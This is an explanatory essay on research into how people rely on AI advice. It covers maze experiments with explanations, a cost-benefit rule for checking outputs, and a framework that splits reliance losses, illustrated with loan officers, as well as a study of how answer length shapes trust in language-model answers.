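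Without explanations, people accepted more wrong answers in the medium mazes than in the small ones. In Study 1, highlighted paths clearly reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes, where they also made participants' final answers more accurate. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a reduction in the medium mazes too, but found no clear evidence of one. They had also predicted that highlights would make no difference in the small mazes. The estimate there was close to zero, but its interval is wide, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

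Written directions led to more overreliance than highlighted paths, and an additional analysis found no difference in overreliance between written directions and no explanation. The lack of difference is evidence against the idea that people trust an AI more merely because it provides an explanation, since written directions should then have increased overreliance compared with no explanation.

The third study tried to make the AI's mistakes as obvious as possible. In one version the highlighted path stopped at a wall, and in another it turned blue after crossing the wall. Participants who saw the blue path accepted none of the AI's wrong answers on average. Only 15 people saw this version, and the study had no hypotheses registered in advance. The design would also be hard to use elsewhere, because a system that can detect its own illegal move could usually correct the answer before showing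 it.

The fifth study measured how much participants valued the highlights. They could earn 100 credits by solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or 50 by solving it with a highlighted path. If they chose the path, the next offer for using it fell to 25 credits, and if they refused, it rose to 75. After five such choices, the number of credits a participant was willing to give up measured how much she valued the easier method. On average, participants gave up 17 more credits for highlights in medium mazes than in small ones. This difference is more convincing because credits were worth half as much money in the small mazes, so participants lost less by giving them up there. Participants also gave up about 19 more credits for highlighted paths than for written directions.

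Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice. Their results support this, since overreliance fell both when checking became easier and when correct answers paid more. But people can respond in the right direction without choosing well. A participant who checks one maze in ten for a cent and two in ten for 50 cents has responded to the higher payment, but may still be checking far too few.

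### How far the mazes generalise

A maze suits this experiment well because the highlighted path is a complete proof of the answer. Anyone who follows it without meeting a wall knows that the exit is right. Most AI explanations prove much less. "Steady income, little debt, no missed payments" may accurately describe why a system recommended a loan, but a loan officer still has to open the bank statements to learn whether the income is steady. An explanation that gave the page and line of each salary payment would be closer to the highlighted path, because it would show the officer where to check.

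Vasconcelos and colleagues point out several other limits. They designed the explanations to be perfect, whereas real systems often produce misleading ones. The participants were online workers with little at stake, and some enjoyed the mazes. In pilot studies, even small interface changes, such as adding a progress bar or giving the AI a name, affected the results. They also cite a study of clinicians who had no time to read explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence of clinical validation.

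Their first attempt to test the theory was less successful. Participants used either one paragraph or five to answer questions about Wikipedia articles. The explanation highlighted the passage that supported the AI's answer. The researchers saw no large effect and stopped early. They later concluded that reading five paragraphs was hardly more work than reading one, because participants could skim for key words. In one of the two attempts, at least 17 of the 57 participants who had five paragraphs and no highlights wrote that they had skimmed, scanned or searched the text.

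That explanation is plausible, but it makes the account hard to test. If explanations fail to reduce overreliance, a researcher can always say that the task was too easy or the explanation too hard, as Vasconcelos and colleagues do for some earlier negative results. Researchers can test the account only if they measure the effort of checking separately from overreliance, as the fifth study began to do with its credits.

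A more ordinary kind of explanation gave worse results in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024). In this experiment, 274 participants received AI advice either alone or with an explanation that showed which features had influenced the AI, examples of similar cases, or both. None of the explanations improved reliance, and those with examples led participants to accept wrong advice more often, even though the examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret.

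The cost-benefit account can explain why these explanations did not help, since a similar case does not prove that the current answer is right. It explains the increase in overreliance less well. People may have treated the examples as evidence that the AI was competent, a possibility that the written directions in the maze study seemed to rule out. Both findings can be true if examples inspire more confidence than a list of turns. The maze study therefore shows that explanations can reduce overreliance when they make checking much easier, but not that they usually do.

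### When a check is worth its cost

The calculation for the loan officer's twenty-minute check is one case of a general rule. A person should check an output if

e · d · L > c

Here e is the probability that the output is wrong, d is the share of errors that a check would catch, L is the loss from accepting an error, and c is the cost of the check. L and c must be in the same unit. The left side is the average loss that a check prevents.

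Suppose an employee uses AI to copy figures from invoices, and each undetected error later takes an hour to fix. The AI makes an error on 20 per cent of invoices, and a check catches 90 per cent of the errors. Checking therefore saves an average of 0.2 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.18 hours, or about 11 minutes, of later work per invoice. It is worthwhile if it takes 6 minutes (0.10 hours), but not if it takes 18 minutes (0.30 hours). The table adds two cases with a more accurate AI, including one in which the figures go into a tax return and an error takes 100 hours to fix.

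| Error rate (e) | Loss per error (L) | Benefit of a check, with d = 0.9 | If a check costs 0.10 | If a check costs 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.18 | Check | Accept |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.018 | Accept | Accept |
| 0.02 | 100 | 1.8 | Check | Check |

The employee in the second row is right to accept every output, including the errors, but doing so with the same AI in the third row would be a serious mistake.

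The rule also implies that checking is worthwhile only when a system's error rate is above c ÷ (d × L). For ordinary invoices and a six-minute check, this threshold is about 11 per cent. For the tax return, it is about 0.11 per cent, or one error in 900. An employee can learn from a few dozen invoices that a system's error rate is below the first threshold, but needs far more cases to learn that it is below the second. Even a system with an error rate of 3 per cent, well above the tax return threshold, has about a one in twenty chance of getting 100 invoices right in a row.

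People can often choose between several checks, and they should then pick the one with the highest value of e · d · L − c, or accept the output if every value is negative. Suppose that, with the 20 per cent error rate, c is 0.30 for a full check and 0.05 for a quick look that catches half of the errors. The full check loses 0.12 on average, and the quick look gains 0.05. The loan officer's glance may be sensible for the same reason, if it catches a fair share of errors.

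The rule assumes that checking never replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. If people wrongly reject a share f of correct outputs, and each such mistake costs M, they should check only when

e · d · L > c + (1 − e) · f · M

When checking the AI that errs on 2 per cent of ordinary invoices, the employee might also change 2 per cent of its correct figures to wrong ones, with each of these mistakes also wasting one hour. Checking would then prevent an average loss of 0.018 hours per invoice but cause an average loss of 0.98 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.0196 hours. She would do better not to check, even if checking took no time.

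In the maze experiments, highlighted paths made the AI's suggestions easier to check, and the size of the bonus changed what participants lost by accepting an error. If they expected the AI to err on one maze in five, as it had during practice, and a check caught 90 per cent of errors, a check was worth 9 cents with the high bonus and 0.18 cents with the low one. At the researchers' standard rate of $4 for 20 minutes, 9 cents pays for 27 seconds of checking and 0.18 cents for about half a second. On money alone, participants who accepted suggestions for the low bonus without checking were behaving reasonably. In the first three studies, a wrong answer cost participants no money.

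Cognitive forcing designs are interfaces that make people think about a case before they can accept the AI's advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly suggest that these designs work by increasing the effort needed to rely on the AI without thinking.

### Three reasons why people check too little

When someone skips a check that the rule recommends, she may be wrong about the error rate or the loss. On the larger loans, the officer's $20 check prevents an average loss of $60. If she believes that the system errs on only 0.2 per cent of files instead of 4 per cent, she will expect the check to save only $3 and accept the output without checking it. Her decision follows from her belief, so the bank should correct the belief, for example, by telling her how many errors a recent audit found.

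An officer may also know the error rate and the loss but not act on them. If asked, she would say that checking a large loan is worth the time, but she has approved files at a glance for so long that she no longer considers opening the statements. Giving her the figures again would probably help little. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in their review that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. This is some evidence for failures of this kind, because instructions ought to help if wrong beliefs were the only cause. The bonus in the fourth maze study shows that people respond to incentives to some extent, but not whether they respond enough.

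Sometimes, however, the user has little to gain from checking. Suppose the system errs on 2 per cent of cases, a check catches 90 per cent of errors, and an error causes a loss of 100, of which the user bears only 1. On average, a check prevents a loss of 1.8, but only 0.018 of that would fall on the user, so she will accept the output unchecked if checking means a loss of 0.10 to her. She is acting sensibly on correct beliefs, and the shortcut is useful to her, but it harms the people who bear the other 99.

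At work, the person who has to check a machine's output is often not the person harmed by its errors. A doctor spends her own time reviewing a record, but the patient suffers if she misses something. A loan officer whose bonus depends on the number of files she completes loses money by checking, while the bank or the borrower pays for a bad loan. Calling such people biased would lead their employers to the wrong remedy, because a course on cognitive biases doesn't change who loses time or money by checking, or who is harmed by an error. Employers could instead give staff paid time for checks or make checks quicker.

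The mismatch can also make people check too much. If the bank punishes an officer for every bad loan but never for slow work, she has a reason to spend an hour on a file where a mistake would cost $50. She rarely accepts a wrong recommendation, but applicants wait longer and the bank pays for the extra hours.

An employer can find out which of these problems it has by asking staff to estimate the error rate and the loss from an error, then comparing their answers with audit data. If the estimates are wrong, it should start by correcting them. If they are right, it can work out whether the staff themselves would benefit from checking. If they would benefit but still don't check, they are failing to act on what they know. If they wouldn't benefit, the employer has to change their incentives or make checking easier.

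### When good advice ends the search for information

The rule treats the AI's output as something to accept or check, but advice also changes what else a person wants to find out. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a person who receives free advice, decides how much more information to gather at a cost, and then acts. This person has no biases. She knows how reliable the advice is, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and gathers the amount of information that is best for her after costs.

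In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to treat patients of three types. Treatment is worth 1 for the 30 per cent who are at low risk, 3 for the 10 per cent who are severely ill, and −3 for the other 60 per cent, whom it harms. Leaving a patient untreated is always worth 0. If the doctor knew everyone's type, her decisions would be worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 per patient on average. She can run tests, which cost more the more uncertainty they remove. Without AI, the best amount of testing gives decisions worth 0.364 and costs 0.244, for a net value of 0.120.

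Now an AI tells the doctor, without error, which patients are severely ill. She treats them all, which is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 per patient. Of the remaining patients, one third are at low risk and would benefit from treatment, but treatment would harm the other two thirds. A test that separated these groups with certainty would cost about 0.64 per patient tested and gain only 0.33, and less thorough tests would also cost more than they gain. The doctor therefore stops testing and treats none of the remaining patients, including the low-risk ones who would have benefited.

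The average value of her decisions has fallen from 0.364 to 0.300 (17.6 per cent), even though the AI made no mistakes. But she no longer spends anything on tests, so the value after testing costs has risen from 0.120 to 0.300. Whether the AI did harm depends on whose resources the tests used. If the hospital paid for them from a budget that can now help other patients, the value after costs is the right measure and the AI was a clear improvement. If the tests mainly took the doctor's own effort, the AI has spared her work but left her patients worse off.

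Chen and colleagues prove that this kind of harm cannot occur when there are only two possibilities, such as whether a patient has a particular disease. Free advice then never makes decisions worse on average, whatever the actions and payoffs. With three or more possibilities, advice can lead a person to stop investigating a distinction that still matters, whereas with two it can only make one of them seem more likely.

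Advice can also draw attention to the wrong distinction. In another example, a person sorts cases into three high-stakes categories, where a correct answer is worth 30, and one routine category, where it is worth 5. The advice usually makes the routine category look more likely, and she shifts her attention towards it. The average value of her answers falls only slightly, from 4.59 to 4.57, while the effort she spends falls by about half. The example shows that a person can become less careful about important cases while still checking.

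Chen and colleagues also prove that making advice easier to interpret can lower the quality of decisions. This is compatible with the maze experiments, where clearer explanations reduced overreliance, because a highlighted path makes the answer easier to verify. A clear summary of a risk score may only make the score easier to use, without making it any easier to order another test. The doctor then understands the advice better but has less reason to seek more information.

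We cannot tell from the model how often any of this happens, because its examples were constructed to prove that it is possible. Real users also seldom know exactly how reliable an AI is. If they overestimate its reliability, they may stop searching even sooner. Underestimating it may lead them to continue searches that they should give up according to the model.

Chen and colleagues recommend that organisations log follow-up tests, record reviews and other checks as well as final decisions. The bank could count how often officers open the statements before and after it introduces the system. A drop could be harmless, since good advice makes some checks unnecessary. To find out, the bank could have someone read the statements in a random sample of files where officers had not opened them, and count how many decisions would have changed.

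## Measuring what reliance on AI costs

A bank can audit past loan files to count how many of an AI system's errors its loan officers accepted. Many studies of AI advice use a similar count and treat every accepted error as the person's fault. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Statistical Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this count can lead to the wrong diagnosis. They propose a way to calculate how much people lose by following an AI too often or too rarely, and how much by following it in the wrong cases.

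### Why counting accepted errors can mislead

By the usual definition, a person relies on an AI appropriately if she accepts its correct outputs and rejects its wrong ones. Nobody can do this every time without already knowing the answers. When a loan officer disagrees with the system, she can know at most how often it is right on similar files. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, she should accept the recommendation, and about one time in ten she will accept an error. Guo and colleagues credit Fok and Weld (2023) with a similar distinction between judging a person's strategy and judging the outcome of each decision.

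The usual definition can also produce contradictory findings. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a person working alone is right in 65, and the same person with the AI's advice is right in 76. She would have done better by always following the AI, so she seems to rely on it too little. But if 16 of her 24 mistakes came from accepting wrong AI answers and only 8 from rejecting correct ones, her main problem by the usual count is overreliance. Guo and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers blamed overreliance even though the AI alone outperformed the people it advised.

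One problem with counting the AI errors a person accepts is that it combines two tasks. The person first has to estimate how likely the AI is to be right, and then decide whether to follow it given that estimate. The count does not show which of the two they got wrong.

The count also gives every wrong choice the same weight. Rejecting a correct recommendation is a small mistake if the system had a 51 per cent chance of being right, but a large one if it had a 95 per cent chance. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023) makes the related criticism that researchers often confuse how people rely on AI with how good their decisions are.

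### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues describe the person as choosing between two answers, her own first judgement and the AI's. They assume that she forms her judgement before she sees the AI's answer, and that she considers the AI's answer before she decides. Her reliance level is the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when the two differ:

γ = P(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ first judgement)

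The framework leaves out cases where the person and the AI agree, because the person's final answer would be the same whichever judgment they followed. It then compares the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| R₀ | Rational baseline | The better of two results: always following the AI, or always following the first judgement |
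| R | Rational benchmark | The best expected result from choosing between the two answers case by case, with full use of the available information |
| Rm | Best result at a given reliance level | The best expected result for someone who must follow the AI as often as the real person does, but may choose the cases |
| B | Observed result | What the real person achieves |
| Δ | R − R₀ | The most that choosing case by case can add to the baseline |

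To calculate Rm, an analyst ranks the disagreements by how much better the AI is likely to do than the person. The ideal decision-maker accepts the AI's answer from the top of the list down, until she has accepted it as often as the real person did. The gap between the benchmark and the observed result then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rm) ÷ Δ

discrimination loss = (Rm − B) ÷ Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, while discrimination loss comes from failing to tell when it is better to follow the AI and when people should rely on their own judgment. Dividing each loss by Δ puts both on a common scale, where 1 equals the entire gain that choosing case by case could have added.

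Guo and colleagues also redefine over-reliance as relying on AI more than the ideal decision-maker would. The term then describes a person's general policy, so accepting a single error no longer proves over-reliance. They measure the losses in whatever the task rewards, such as money or correct answers, so a serious mistake can count for more than a minor one.

### Four loan officers and the same hundred files

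Suppose a bank now knows the right decision for 100 past files on which the system and an officer's first judgement disagreed. The system was right on 70, so the officer was right on the other 30. Sixty of the applicants were salaried, and the system was right on 54 of them. The other 40 were self-employed, and it was right on only 16.

The best policy is to follow the system for salaried applicants and the officer's first judgement for self-employed ones. This gives 54 + 24 = 78 right decisions, which is the benchmark R. Always following the system gives 70 and never following it gives 30, so the baseline is 70 and Δ is 78 − 70 = 8. The table compares four officers who form the same first judgements but use the system differently.

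| How the officer uses the system | Reliance level | Wrong outputs accepted | B | Rm | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it for salaried applicants only | 60% | 6 of 30 | 78 | 78 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows it | 100% | 30 of 30 | 70 | 70 | 1 | 0 |
| Follows it on 80 files picked at random | 80% | 24 of 30 | 62 | 74 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Follows it on 60 files picked at random | 60% | 18 of 30 | 54 | 78 | 0 | 3 |

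The officer in the last row has exactly the ideal reliance level, but she gets only 54 of the 100 files right. The system is right on 70 per cent of the 60 files where she follows it, which gives 42, and her own judgement is right on 30 per cent of the other 40, which gives 12. The officer who always follows the system accepts all of its errors and still makes 16 more right decisions.

Among the three officers who ignore the type of applicant, those who accept fewer wrong recommendations also make fewer right decisions. A bank that judged them by overreliance alone would rank them from least to most accurate. Even the best officer accepts 6 wrong recommendations and rejects 16 correct ones. The usual definition counts these 22 decisions as faults, although she could not have avoided them with the information she had.

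### Three published experiments, re-analysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from three earlier experiments. They plot the results without stating most of the values, so readers can see which loss is larger but not exactly how much larger.

In the experiment by Lai and Tan (2019), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The re-analysis covers five versions in which participants saw the AI's answer: alone, with a statement of the AI's accuracy, with example reviews, with a heat map of important words, or with a random heat map. Lai and Tan had found that people performed better and accepted the AI's answers more often as the interface gave them more information from the AI, with the accuracy statement ranked highest.

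In the re-analysis, the AI alone did better than the participants in all five versions. Rm was also below the AI's result, so at the same reliance level, participants would have done worse than the AI even if they had chosen perfectly when to follow it. That can happen only when people follow an AI too rarely. Someone who follows it too often, but rejects only wrong advice, does at least as well as the AI alone.

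The benchmark was only slightly higher than the AI's result, because people's own judgements added little to the AI's. Guo and colleagues conclude that the task was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together than either alone. Such a task can still show whether an interface stops people from making the AI's results worse.

Participants who saw the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as those who saw the heat map, but a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that people learned from the accuracy statement how the AI's answers relate to the truth, which a heat map does not show. This explanation is incomplete, because the statement is the same for every review and cannot by itself identify the doubtful ones. The statement could help if people compared the AI's accuracy with their own confidence and overruled the AI only on reviews they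 felt sure about.

Bansal and colleagues (2021) chose tasks on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. Guo and colleagues re-analysed the task that used multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants saw the AI's answer with no explanation, an explanation of its most likely answer, explanations of its two most likely answers, or one or two explanations depending on the case. In all four versions, participants using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their performance. Explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance.

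The re-analysis supports only part of this diagnosis. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. They remained far below the benchmark mainly because they chose poorly which of the AI's answers to accept. Making them more sceptical of the AI in general would therefore have helped little, even though the usual measure indicated overreliance.

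In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), participants predicted the risk that a defendant would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction together with the defendant's profile, while others made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues find a smaller reliance loss among those who predicted first, but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Predicting first may have brought people closer to the right level of reliance without helping them see when the AI was wrong.

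This result needs confirmation. Guo and colleagues repeat the analysis in an appendix, using a different estimate of the benchmark. They write that all their conclusions held, but one sentence in the appendix states the opposite about reliance loss.

Participants in a study by Fogliato and colleagues gave both a probability of re-arrest and a yes-or-no answer, and Guo and colleagues conclude that people were better at the probabilities. Their scoring rule accounts for at least some of the difference. It gives 1 − (answer − outcome)² points, where the outcome is 1 for a re-arrest and 0 otherwise. Someone who knows nothing about the defendants would score 0.75 by answering 50 per cent every time, but would average only 0.5 by guessing yes or no at random.

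### Which remedy each loss suggests

A large reliance loss suggests that a person is wrong about the AI's overall accuracy or about the stakes. The remedy is to give her better figures, as it is for someone who skips checks because of such a mistake. Guo and colleagues point out that if she already knows both, the researchers may have misjudged what she is trying to achieve. For example, a loan officer who overrules the system more often than seems ideal may know that the bank punishes bad loans more severely than the study assumed.

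A large discrimination loss suggests that the person needs help telling cases apart. Guo and colleagues propose explanations that show how the AI's past recommendations compared with the truth. Widely used methods such as LIME and SHAP instead show which features influenced the AI's output. For the loan officers, each self-employed applicant's file could include a note that the system was right in only 40 per cent of past disagreements about such applicants.

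The person may also be misjudging herself. Guo and colleagues note that discrimination loss can come from misjudging either the AI's chance of being right or one's own, and that their framework does not separate the two. If an officer overrates her skill with salaried applicants, seeing her own record in past disagreements with the AI will help her more than further details about the system.

The losses are more reliable for diagnosing a problem than for choosing a remedy. The officer who always follows the system has a discrimination loss of 0, but this doesn't show that she can tell good recommendations from bad ones, because she has never had to choose which to follow. If the bank only tells her to overrule the system more often, she may pick 40 files at random and fall from 70 right decisions to 54. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a remedy aimed at one loss will probably affect the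 other.

Such advice is simple to check in yes-or-no cases, because overruling the AI increases the number of correct decisions only if more than half of the overruled outputs are wrong. The officer who picked 40 files at random overruled 12 wrong recommendations and 28 correct ones. The officer who paid attention to the type of applicant overruled 24 wrong ones and 16 correct ones. Whenever a bank later learns the right decisions, it can calculate the share of overruled outputs that were wrong from its own records, without estimating a benchmark.

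### What the benchmark requires

Using the framework requires recording each person's judgement before she sees the AI's answer. In Guo and colleagues' illustrative study, 200 people each predict 20 outcomes alone and then again with the AI, which gives 4,000 pairs of decisions. At work, an officer usually sees the recommendation as soon as she opens the file. The bank could ask her to record a judgement first, but this would take time and might change how she uses the system, as it may have done in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment.

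The analyst must also know the right answers, but the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. An analyst who estimates the losses from approved loans alone cannot tell which officers turned down good applicants.

Even with complete records, the benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, because an analyst who sees each case only once cannot tell how often the system is right on similar ones. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, they treat the patterns in the data as certain, which for a unique case amounts to knowing the answer. For the lower bound, they group similar cases and test the groups on held-out data. Their main results use the upper bound, and they report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions.

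The upper bound can bring back the hindsight that the framework was meant to remove. If all 100 loan files were unique, the upper bound would be 100 right decisions, because either the officer or the system is right in every disagreement. The officer who used the applicants' employment type as well as possible would then have a reliance loss of 0.33 and a discrimination loss of 0.40. The large discrimination loss in Bansal and colleagues' experiment may therefore include errors that nobody could have avoided, but the check with the lower bound makes it unlikely that such errors explain the whole result.

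Guo and colleagues call R an upper limit on what people can achieve, but this holds only if people choose between their own answer and the AI's with the information they already have. An officer who opens the bank statements may learn something that neither she nor the system had considered. A person who sees that the AI disagrees with her on a multiple-choice LSAT question may reread it and find that both answers were wrong. The framework also does not fit numerical estimates well, because a person can settle on a figure between her own and the AI's.

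### Effort, fairness and skill

The benchmark leaves out the effort of deciding, so a person who sensibly skips a laborious comparison of the two answers will appear to have lost something. It also leaves out fairness, unless someone builds it into the score. The best of the four officers makes the wrong decision for 6 of the 60 salaried applicants (10 per cent) and 16 of the 40 self-employed ones (40 per cent). Both her losses are 0, but self-employed applicants could still reasonably complain. A bank could give more weight to errors on their files, but it would first have to decide how much accuracy to give up on other files.

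Loss of skill is harder to include because it appears only over time. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish accepting a wrong output from depending on AI for tasks one could do oneself. Either can happen without the other, and both can erode skills. They consider slower mental arithmetic a minor loss, since calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. Losing the ability to reason critically would be worse, because people need that ability to judge the AI's output and to do other tasks.

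A single-session study cannot detect such a decline, and repeated measurements could even hide it. If an officer stops thinking carefully about files, her first judgements become less accurate and add less to the system's, which lowers the benchmark. She may then come closer to the benchmark while her decisions get worse. To notice this, the bank would have to track the accuracy of her first judgements separately, for example by giving her a few files each month without a recommendation.

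### What current studies measure

Few of these refinements are in common use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, selected from 729 search results, that objectively measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Most were published between 2023 and 2025. Sixteen measured the accuracy of final decisions, 13 measured overreliance and 8 measured underreliance. The review does not list Guo and colleagues' two losses among the measures used.

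According to the review's list, five of the 13 studies that measured overreliance did not measure underreliance. Such a study can make a harmful remedy look successful. If a warning led the officer who follows every recommendation to follow only 60, chosen at random, the errors she accepts would fall from 30 to 18. A researcher who measured only overreliance would report a large improvement and miss the 28 correct recommendations that she now rejects.

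Studies also differ in what they call overreliance. Ten of the studies took what Raees and Papangelis describe as a traditional view, which counts any acceptance of a wrong output. In an appendix, they instead define overreliance as the number of correct first judgements that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI, divided by the number of disagreements. The officer who always follows the system accepted all 30 wrong outputs, so her overreliance is 100 per cent on the traditional view. By the appendix's formula, it is 30 out of 100, or 30 per cent.

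The traditional view also counts cases in which the AI may have had no influence. Suppose the officer's first judgement matches the system's advice on another 200 files, and both are wrong on 10 of them. Those 10 count as accepted errors, although she would have made them without the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore warns that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first judgement matches the advice.

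Ten other studies avoided this problem with an approach that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. It looks only at disagreements in which either the person or the AI was right at first, and uses two measures:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first judgement and correct advice in which the person switches to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a correct first judgement and wrong advice in which the person keeps her own answer.

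These measures are more informative than a single overreliance rate, because someone who always follows the AI scores 100 per cent on the first and 0 on the second. But they still depend on the outcome of each decision. The best of the four officers scores 54 out of 70 (77 per cent) for relative AI reliance and 24 out of 30 (80 per cent) for relative self-reliance. A researcher who did not know the benchmark might take both scores as evidence that she needed training.

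The remaining two studies asked whether AI's influence on people was beneficial or harmful. In 20 of the 22 studies, people decided first and could then revise their answer, so researchers usually recorded the data that Guo and colleagues' framework requires. Many could therefore calculate the two losses from data they already have. The results would still be difficult to generalise to professional work, because 20 of the studies tested novices and 7 used a simulated AI.

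### When there is no single answer to accept

These measures assume that the AI gives one answer, which is either right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this assumption often fails for large language models. A loan officer might ask a model to summarise a file, question a claim in the summary, request a draft decision and then rewrite its last paragraph. She has accepted some of the model's output and rejected the rest, and the summary may have shaped her first judgement. If the model gives arguments for both approval and refusal, it is unclear which decision would count as following its advice.

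Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of a model's text people keep, how its influence develops over a conversation, and whether people open its sources. These measures describe what people do but not whether it was sensible. For example, an officer who keeps 95 per cent of an accurate summary has saved time without any loss. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest planting errors in the text. Researchers can learn more this way because they know which parts the reader should have rejected, but they would still have to ask whether a careful reader could have found the errors with the information available.

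For personal advice and other questions without a correct answer, Ibrahim and colleagues propose looking at what happens to the user, if necessary weeks later. They would count a person as having relied too much if she followed the model and did not achieve what she wanted. This makes overreliance measurable, but it judges people by their luck as well as their decisions. Someone who takes a job on a model's sound advice, and loses it when the company unexpectedly closes, would count as having relied too much. Comparing many people who received such advice with similar people who did not would give a fairer estimate of the harm from following it.

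## Judging AI answers by their length and fluency

People who ask a chatbot a question they can't answer themselves have no first judgement to compare with the AI's. If they also have no time to check the answer, they have to judge it by its length, detail, fluency, confident tone and whether it cites sources. People judge each other's answers by these cues too. Relying on a cue makes sense only if answers that have it are more often right.

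### What people believe about a model's answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was right. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions. All three models are now old.

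The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, confidence was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option relative to the others. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

They measured calibration error and discrimination. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a participant gives 50 answers an 80 per cent chance of being right and only 30 of them are, the gap for those answers is 20 percentage points, or 0.20. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

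| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, participants | Discrimination, model | Discrimination, participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

Participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities distinguished the two fairly well. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic of a multiple-choice question did no better than the rest.

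Participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, but the choice of questions may explain some of this. The researchers included about equal numbers of questions at each level of model confidence, which made hard questions unusually common. GPT-4o mini answered 85 per cent of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63 per cent of the 336 in the experiment. A participant used to the higher rate would therefore seem overconfident in the model. The choice of questions does not explain why participants were poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, because that measure depends only on how they ranked the answers.

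A second experiment varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. Long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while other answers came with only a statement of certainty, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long ones. But they were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the explanations were long. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements, and the statistical analysis gave moderate evidence of no difference.

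The researchers set the length of each answer by instruction, regardless of whether the answer was right, so length carried no information about accuracy in this experiment. The result shows that people use length as a cue, but it doesn't show whether length helps them judge accuracy in other settings.

### How to measure a cue

Take-the-best, the heuristic that Gigerenzer and Goldstein proposed in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996), checks cues in order of their validity. To find the validity of detail as a cue, take pairs of answers of which one is right and the other wrong, and always choose the more detailed one. Then

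cue validity = R ÷ (R + W)

where R is the number of pairs in which this choice is right, and W the number in which it is wrong. Pairs in which both answers are equally detailed do not count, because the cue does not favour either one.

Suppose a woman often asks two colleagues the same question and gets different answers. The more detailed answer is right in 70 of 100 such pairs, so detail has a validity of 0.7. She then starts asking two chatbots instead, and the more detailed answer is right in only 50 of 100 pairs. Detail now has a validity of 0.5, so choosing the more detailed answer is no better than tossing a coin. But reading the answers feels the same as before, and she is just as sure of her choices.

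Her misplaced confidence can also lead her to skip useful checks. Suppose a wrong answer wastes 20 minutes of her time, and a 7-minute check catches 90 per cent of errors. When 30 per cent of her choices are wrong, a check saves 0.3 × 0.9 × 20 = 5.4 minutes on average, which is less than it takes, so she is right to skip it. When half are wrong, it saves 9 minutes and she should check. If she still believes that the detailed answer is right 70 per cent of the time, she will keep accepting it without checking.

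Even a valid cue is of little use if it rarely differs between answers. A colleague's clumsy, hesitant reply may be a sign that he is guessing, but if a chatbot writes every answer in the same polished prose, someone who sees fluency as a sign of knowledge will trust nearly all of them. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that users may mistake stylistic polish for reliability, because current models write fluently and confidently by default.

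Ignoring ties, the discrimination scores in the table have the same form as cue validity. Users could not see the models' internal confidence, which had a validity of about 0.75 to 0.78. Their own impressions had a validity of about 0.6.

### Are longer answers more accurate?

Detail might be a sign that a person's answer is right, plausibly because someone who doesn't know the answer usually has little to write, and inventing details takes effort and risks embarrassment. But a language model can produce a page of detail for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

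The 70 per cent figure for human answers is only an illustration, however. Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which people found longer arguments more persuasive even when they had no more substance, including one study of peer reviews of scientific papers. This research shows how readers respond to length, not how often the longer of two human answers is right.

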